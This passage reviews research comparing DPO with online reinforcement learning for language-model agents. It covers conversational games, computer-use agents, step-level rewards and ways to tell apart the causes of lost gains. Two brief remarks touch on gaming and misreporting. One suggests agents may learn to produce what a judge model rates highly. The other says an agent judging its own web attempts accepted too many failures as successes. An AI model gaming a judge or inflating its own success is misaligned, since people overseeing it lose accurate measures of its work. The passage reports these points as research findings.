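A gain can also disappear when the task changes. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained models on a set of conversational games, then tested them on new rounds of those games and on unfamiliar games. On both tests, DPO left the models worse than the fine-tuned versions they started from. GRPO improved the smaller model least on the training games, but was the only method that improved it on unfamiliar ones.

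### Practised games and new games

The models practised seven games, including Taboo and three versions of Wordle. The games new to them included Codenames, a text adventure and map navigation. In Taboo, one player describes a word such as "ugly" without using certain related words, and another tries to guess it. A program passes the messages between the players and checks the rules, so the result doesn't depend on a judge.

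A model's score is the share of games it finishes within the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. For example, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model finished 70.5 per cent of the practised games with an average quality of 56.9, which gives a score of 40.1.

Horst and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.1 on successful games played by many other models, then tried two kinds of DPO. The first compared whole dialogues, preferring a successful game to a lost or abandoned one with the same opening instructions. The second compared single turns, using two different replies to the same history. For GRPO, the smaller model played each game eight times and learned from the scores. This took too much compute to repeat with the larger model.

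In the table, "general questions" is accuracy on two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and "instructions" is a test of following written instructions.

| Model and training | Practised games | New games | General questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 |
| 8B, fine-tuning | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
| 8B, fine-tuning, then DPO on dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 68.4 |
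| 8B, fine-tuning, then DPO on turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 70.8 |
| 8B, GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| 8B, fine-tuning, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 75.8 |
| 70B, untrained | 37.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 | 85.2 |
| 70B, fine-tuning | 53.6 | 54.4 | 44.9 | 79.4 |
| 70B, fine-tuning, then DPO on dialogues | 36.9 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 82.3 |
| 70B, fine-tuning, then DPO on turns | 38.7 | 50.7 | 44.9 | 85.7 |

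After DPO, the smaller model kept about two-thirds of its fine-tuning gain on the practised games, while the larger model lost nearly all of its own. Fine-tuning had also made the larger model better at new games, and DPO reversed some or all of that improvement.

Most of the loss in general skills came from supervised fine-tuning, before DPO. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on general questions by 12 points, and DPO on whole dialogues lowered the score by another 3. Comparing the DPO models only with the original models would wrongly attribute the whole loss to DPO. DPO restored some of the ability to follow instructions.

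When the larger model's performance dropped after DPO on dialogues, the average quality of its practised games rose from 65.7 to 70.4, but the share it finished within the rules fell from 81.6 to 52.4 per cent. Its ability to follow the rules and the required format may have declined more than its skill at playing. Average quality could also have risen because the games it still finished were the easier ones.

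GRPO's advantage is limited to new games and general skills. When applied after fine-tuning, it lowered the score on practised games from 40.1 to 24.3, a bigger drop than DPO caused. The lower score is so close to that of GRPO without fine-tuning that the online stage seems to have undone most of what the model had learned from fine-tuning.

Horst and colleagues tentatively suggest that the DPO models overfitted, and that likelihood displacement, in which the preferred reply becomes less probable along with the rejected one, may have contributed. The data may also be partly responsible. Taboo supplied 46 per cent of the dialogue pairs, the three Wordle games supplied 61 per cent of the turn pairs, and one practised game, Private-Shared, supplied none. The score gives every game equal weight, so a model that got worse at a neglected game would lose points. The turn pairs also rest on the assumption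 that every reply in a successful game was good, which Horst and colleagues list as a limitation.

The comparison with GRPO reflects differences in training data as well as algorithm. GRPO learned from the model's own games, while both kinds of DPO learned from games that other models had played.

### Fifteen actions or fifty

In *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025) found a gain that depended on how long the agent was allowed to work. Their agent, UI-TARS-2B, is a 2-billion-parameter model that operates a computer from screenshots and is small enough to run on a personal machine.

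The training tasks each consist of an instruction, a screenshot and the correct next action. The agent wrote ten possible actions for each task, and GPT-4o scored them from 0 to 100 with the correct answer in view. Most scored 0. The researchers built preference pairs in two ways:

- The correct answer wins against any of the agent's actions that scored below 80.
- The agent's higher-scoring action wins against its lower-scoring one.

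They trained one model on each set of pairs and a third on both. They tested the models on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop applications. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training pairs | Up to 15 actions | Up to 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| Correct answer against the agent's action | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent's better action against its worse one | 8.5 | 8.9 |
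| Both | 9.3 | 8.2 |

With 15 actions, the model trained on both sets improved on the original by 2.4 percentage points (35 per cent in relative terms), or about nine more tasks. With 50 actions, the best DPO model was ahead of the original by less than one task, and the model trained on both sets was behind it by two.

The gap closed mainly because the original agent's success rate rose by 1.9 points with the extra time, while the DPO models' rates changed by between −1.1 and +0.4 points. DPO may have taught the agent to finish sooner on tasks it could already complete given enough time. That is still useful when every action takes time, and two of the three DPO models did better with 15 actions than the original did with 50.

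Luo and colleagues suggest that errors build up in longer attempts, especially if training favoured short ones. Their failure analysis gives this some support, because the agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same wrong action. Training on single screenshots from a dataset wouldn't prepare it for screens produced by its own mistakes. But hardware also failed during some of the 50-action runs, so part of the decline may be unrelated to DPO.

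### Using DPO to supply rewards for reinforcement learning

DPO and online reinforcement learning can also work together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use DPO to train a second model that scores single actions, and then train the agent on those scores. Each round has four stages:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times, and the environment or a judge scores each attempt.
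2. The scoring model trains with trajectory-level DPO on pairs of better and worse attempts. The reference policy is the agent that has just made those attempts.
3. The scoring model gives every action a reward.
4. The agent trains on the result of each attempt and the rewards for its actions.

An action's reward is its scaled log-ratio. With $\pi_\phi$ as the scoring model and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the agent that made the attempts, it is

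$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

By the telescoping argument, a perfectly trained scoring model in a deterministic environment would score each action as its immediate reward, if any, plus the resulting change in the state's value. The model learns how to divide credit among actions from comparisons of whole attempts, so nobody has to label individual actions.

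The agent's update then combines two advantages:

$$A_t=A^{\text{attempt}}+\alpha\,A_t^{\text{action}}$$

The first advantage compares the attempt's final reward with the average of the eight, as in GRPO. The second compares the action's reward with the average over all actions in the eight attempts. Each difference is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards being compared. Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed, so each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. If a good early search in a failed attempt has an action advantage of +1.0, and $\alpha$ is 1, its total advantage is +0.42. Training then makes the search more probable even though the attempt failed, whereas ordinary GRPO would make it less probable.

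Liu and colleagues tested the method with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on WebShop and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can't always undo a careless push. The table gives success rates in per cent over three runs. RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of the others. GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took in exactly the same state.

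| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with implicit step rewards | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

The step rewards raised RLOO's success rate by 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban, both much more than the variation between runs. With these rewards, RLOO's lead over GiGPO is clear only on VisualSokoban. All the figures are probably a little high, because Liu and colleagues used each method's best validation score.

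The gain also depends on the weight $\alpha$. In single runs on WebShop, the success rate was 89.1 per cent with $\alpha = 1$, 79.7 with 0.5 and 78.1 with 2, compared with 76.6 for RLOO alone. Scoring every token instead of every action gave 82.0. Liu and colleagues think token-level rewards are so fine-grained that they add noise over long attempts.

In SOTOPIA, Liu and colleagues also compared the method with DPO applied directly to the agent. The table gives goal scores out of 10 for Llama-3.1-8B talking with itself. The stored pairs were collected for SDPO, but here DPO compares whole conversations.

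| Training | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on stored pairs | 6.40 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on fresh pairs | 6.68 | 8.46 |
| GRPO | 7.92 | 9.12 |
| GRPO with implicit step rewards | 8.06 | 9.20 |

Switching DPO from stored to fresh pairs closed only about a fifth of the gap to GRPO, so old data can't be the main reason DPO did worse here. DPO reduces each pair to a winner and a loser, while GRPO uses the sizes of the scores and compares eight attempts at once. Unlike DPO, GRPO also started from the original model, without fine-tuning.

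The step rewards themselves added little when the agent talked to itself. On hard tasks, its score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale, a gain about as large as the spread between runs. With GPT-4o as the partner, the score rose from 6.68 to 7.16, a more convincing gain of 7 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe these improvements as 14 and 48 per cent, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points.

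All these scores come from a language-model judge, and such scores can diverge from verified success, as Kang and colleagues found. The online methods also trained on such ratings, so some of GRPO's lead over DPO may come from learning to produce what the judge rates highly.

### When developers kept DPO and when they moved on

ByteDance changed how it trained its computer-use agents within a year. *UI-TARS* (January 2025) describes three training phases, the last of which used DPO. The agent worked through tasks on hundreds of virtual computers, and human annotators marked its wrong actions and supplied the right ones. Each wrong action and its correction formed a pair for step-level DPO. Annotators also wrote the action that should follow a mistake, such as reopening a page closed by accident, and the agent learned these recoveries through fine-tuning.

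On OSWorld, with a limit of 15 actions, DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 17.7 to 18.7 per cent (about 4 more tasks) and the 72-billion-parameter agent's from 18.8 to 22.7 per cent (about 14 more). With 50 actions, the larger agent reached 24.6 per cent, so the pattern that Luo and colleagues found with a much smaller agent isn't universal. The developers published DPO results only for OSWorld because it benefited most, so the gains elsewhere were presumably smaller.

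By September, DPO was no longer one of the training stages. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning. The developers considered it inefficient to correct stored attempts, because this reveals a weakness only after the agent has failed. Annotators now watch the agent as it works and either accept its proposed action or replace it. This resembles DAgger because the expert helps in states that the current agent reaches.

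For the online stage they chose PPO, which had done badly in the ETO paper but beat GRPO in their early tests. They also found that the network that estimates the value of each state often gave estimates that ran opposite to the rewards the agent actually earned. This may explain some of PPO's earlier failures. Training this network before training the agent led to consistently higher rewards.

Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned agent's success rate from 83.7 to 88.2 per cent on a benchmark of live websites. Training focused on browsers, but scores also rose from 43.0 to 47.5 on OSWorld and from 64.6 to 73.3 on a set of Android phone tasks. These figures compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, not with DPO. The newer agent also had a different base model and more data, so its large lead over its predecessor is weak evidence about the effect of changing the method.

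The switch required the developers to run several thousand virtual machines and write programs to check the outcomes of games. For web tasks without a known answer, the agent itself judged the attempts, and it still accepted too many failures as successes.

The gains from online reinforcement learning vary by environment. Xi and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B without any fine-tuning on demonstrations, and found the largest gains in simulated worlds with clear rules. In ScienceWorld, the score rose from 1.5 to 50.5. The gains were smaller on realistic websites, where success rose from 9.8 to 26.0 per cent, and on search tasks, where it rose from 18.8 to 38.3 per cent.

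These gains can also vanish. When Xi and colleagues allowed up to ten turns per search task from the start, rewards rose quickly and then collapsed. With a limit of five, training was stable but levelled off, so they started with a low limit and raised it in stages. UI-TARS-2 also got worse at three of the fifteen games it trained on during reinforcement learning, although its average rose from 44 to 60 per cent of the human score.

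Other developers have kept preference training for practical reasons. Yu and colleagues trained their coding agents with DPO and the added reward for variety. Their 30-billion-parameter agent ranked first among open-weight models on SWE-bench Lite. It ranked fourth on SWE-bench Verified, behind only models more than ten times its size.

In 2026, Li and colleagues, who developed CSO, kept using DPO rather than online reinforcement learning for their 8-billion-parameter research agent. They argue that online training takes too many resources because it requires running complete attempts throughout, and that it is hard to learn from rewards given only at the end. Their version retains one advantage of online learning by collecting new failures after each round.

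Preference training can also come before online training, as it did for the research agent Thomson and the search agent Bathys. The choice between the two seems to depend largely on what a developer has the resources to run. DPO suits teams that have corrections or stored attempts but can't keep thousands of environments running. Its results aren't always worse than those of online training. Agentic-DPO nearly tied with GRPO on customer-service conversations.

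### Telling the causes of a vanished gain apart

A lower score on a new test or after another round of training can have several causes, which need different remedies. For each cause, the table gives a comparison that would help isolate it.

| Possible cause | Comparison to make | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow data | New tasks in practised environments, and tasks in new environments | The gain holds only in practised environments |
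| Binary rewards | The same tasks with and without partial credit | Partial credit restores the gain |
| Strong starting model | The same training from a weaker model | Only the weaker model improves |
| New states | Single actions after a correct history, and complete attempts | Single actions improve but complete attempts don't |
| Overfitting | Training tasks and similar held-out tasks after each round | Scores rise on the first and fall on the second |

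Narrow training data can explain only part of the Playpen results. It could explain why the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model improved greatly on practised games and slipped on new ones. But DPO then also lowered scores on new rounds of the practised games, which unfamiliar environments can't explain. Overfitting or likelihood displacement could have caused that drop. Tracking the probability of the preferred responses in the training pairs would help distinguish the two, because a fall would suggest displacement.

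Binary rewards limit learning most when the agent is very weak or very strong. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each task, with the same chance of success each time. If that chance is 50 per cent, 88 per cent of tasks produce both a success and a failure. If it is 90 per cent, only 34 per cent do, and if it is 5 per cent, only 19 per cent do. The remaining tasks provide no preference pair for DPO and no difference in reward for GRPO to learn from. A strong starting model and a binary reward therefore make each other's effects worse, so a developer may need to change one while holding the other fixed to see which matters.

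A strong starting model can't explain Luo and colleagues' results, because their original agent failed more than 90 per cent of tasks even with 50 actions. New states are a more plausible explanation, though the hardware failures would have to be ruled out first. The effect of model size is also inconsistent. The two UI-TARS agents started about a point apart, but the larger one gained nearly four times as much from DPO. In Playpen, the larger model lost about twice as much from DPO as the smaller one.

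Song and colleagues attributed ETO's decline over repeated rounds to overfitting. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline on the easiest GAIA questions, where ETO fell below the fine-tuned agent by the third round. They attributed it to the loss, which penalises good actions along with bad ones in every failed attempt. CSO started from the same agent and kept its gain through the third round, which gives their explanation some support. This comparison isn't conclusive, because CSO also gets new expert actions in each round and the test has only 39 questions.

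Wrong labels may be another cause. When Li and colleagues trained the agent on a judge's scores for single actions, without checking them in the environment, accuracy rose from 46.2 to 53.3 per cent on the easiest questions but didn't change on the two harder levels. The researchers think the judge was less accurate on complex problems. With the check added, accuracy on the middle level rose from 34.6 to 48.1 per cent, so the agent could improve on at least some harder questions.
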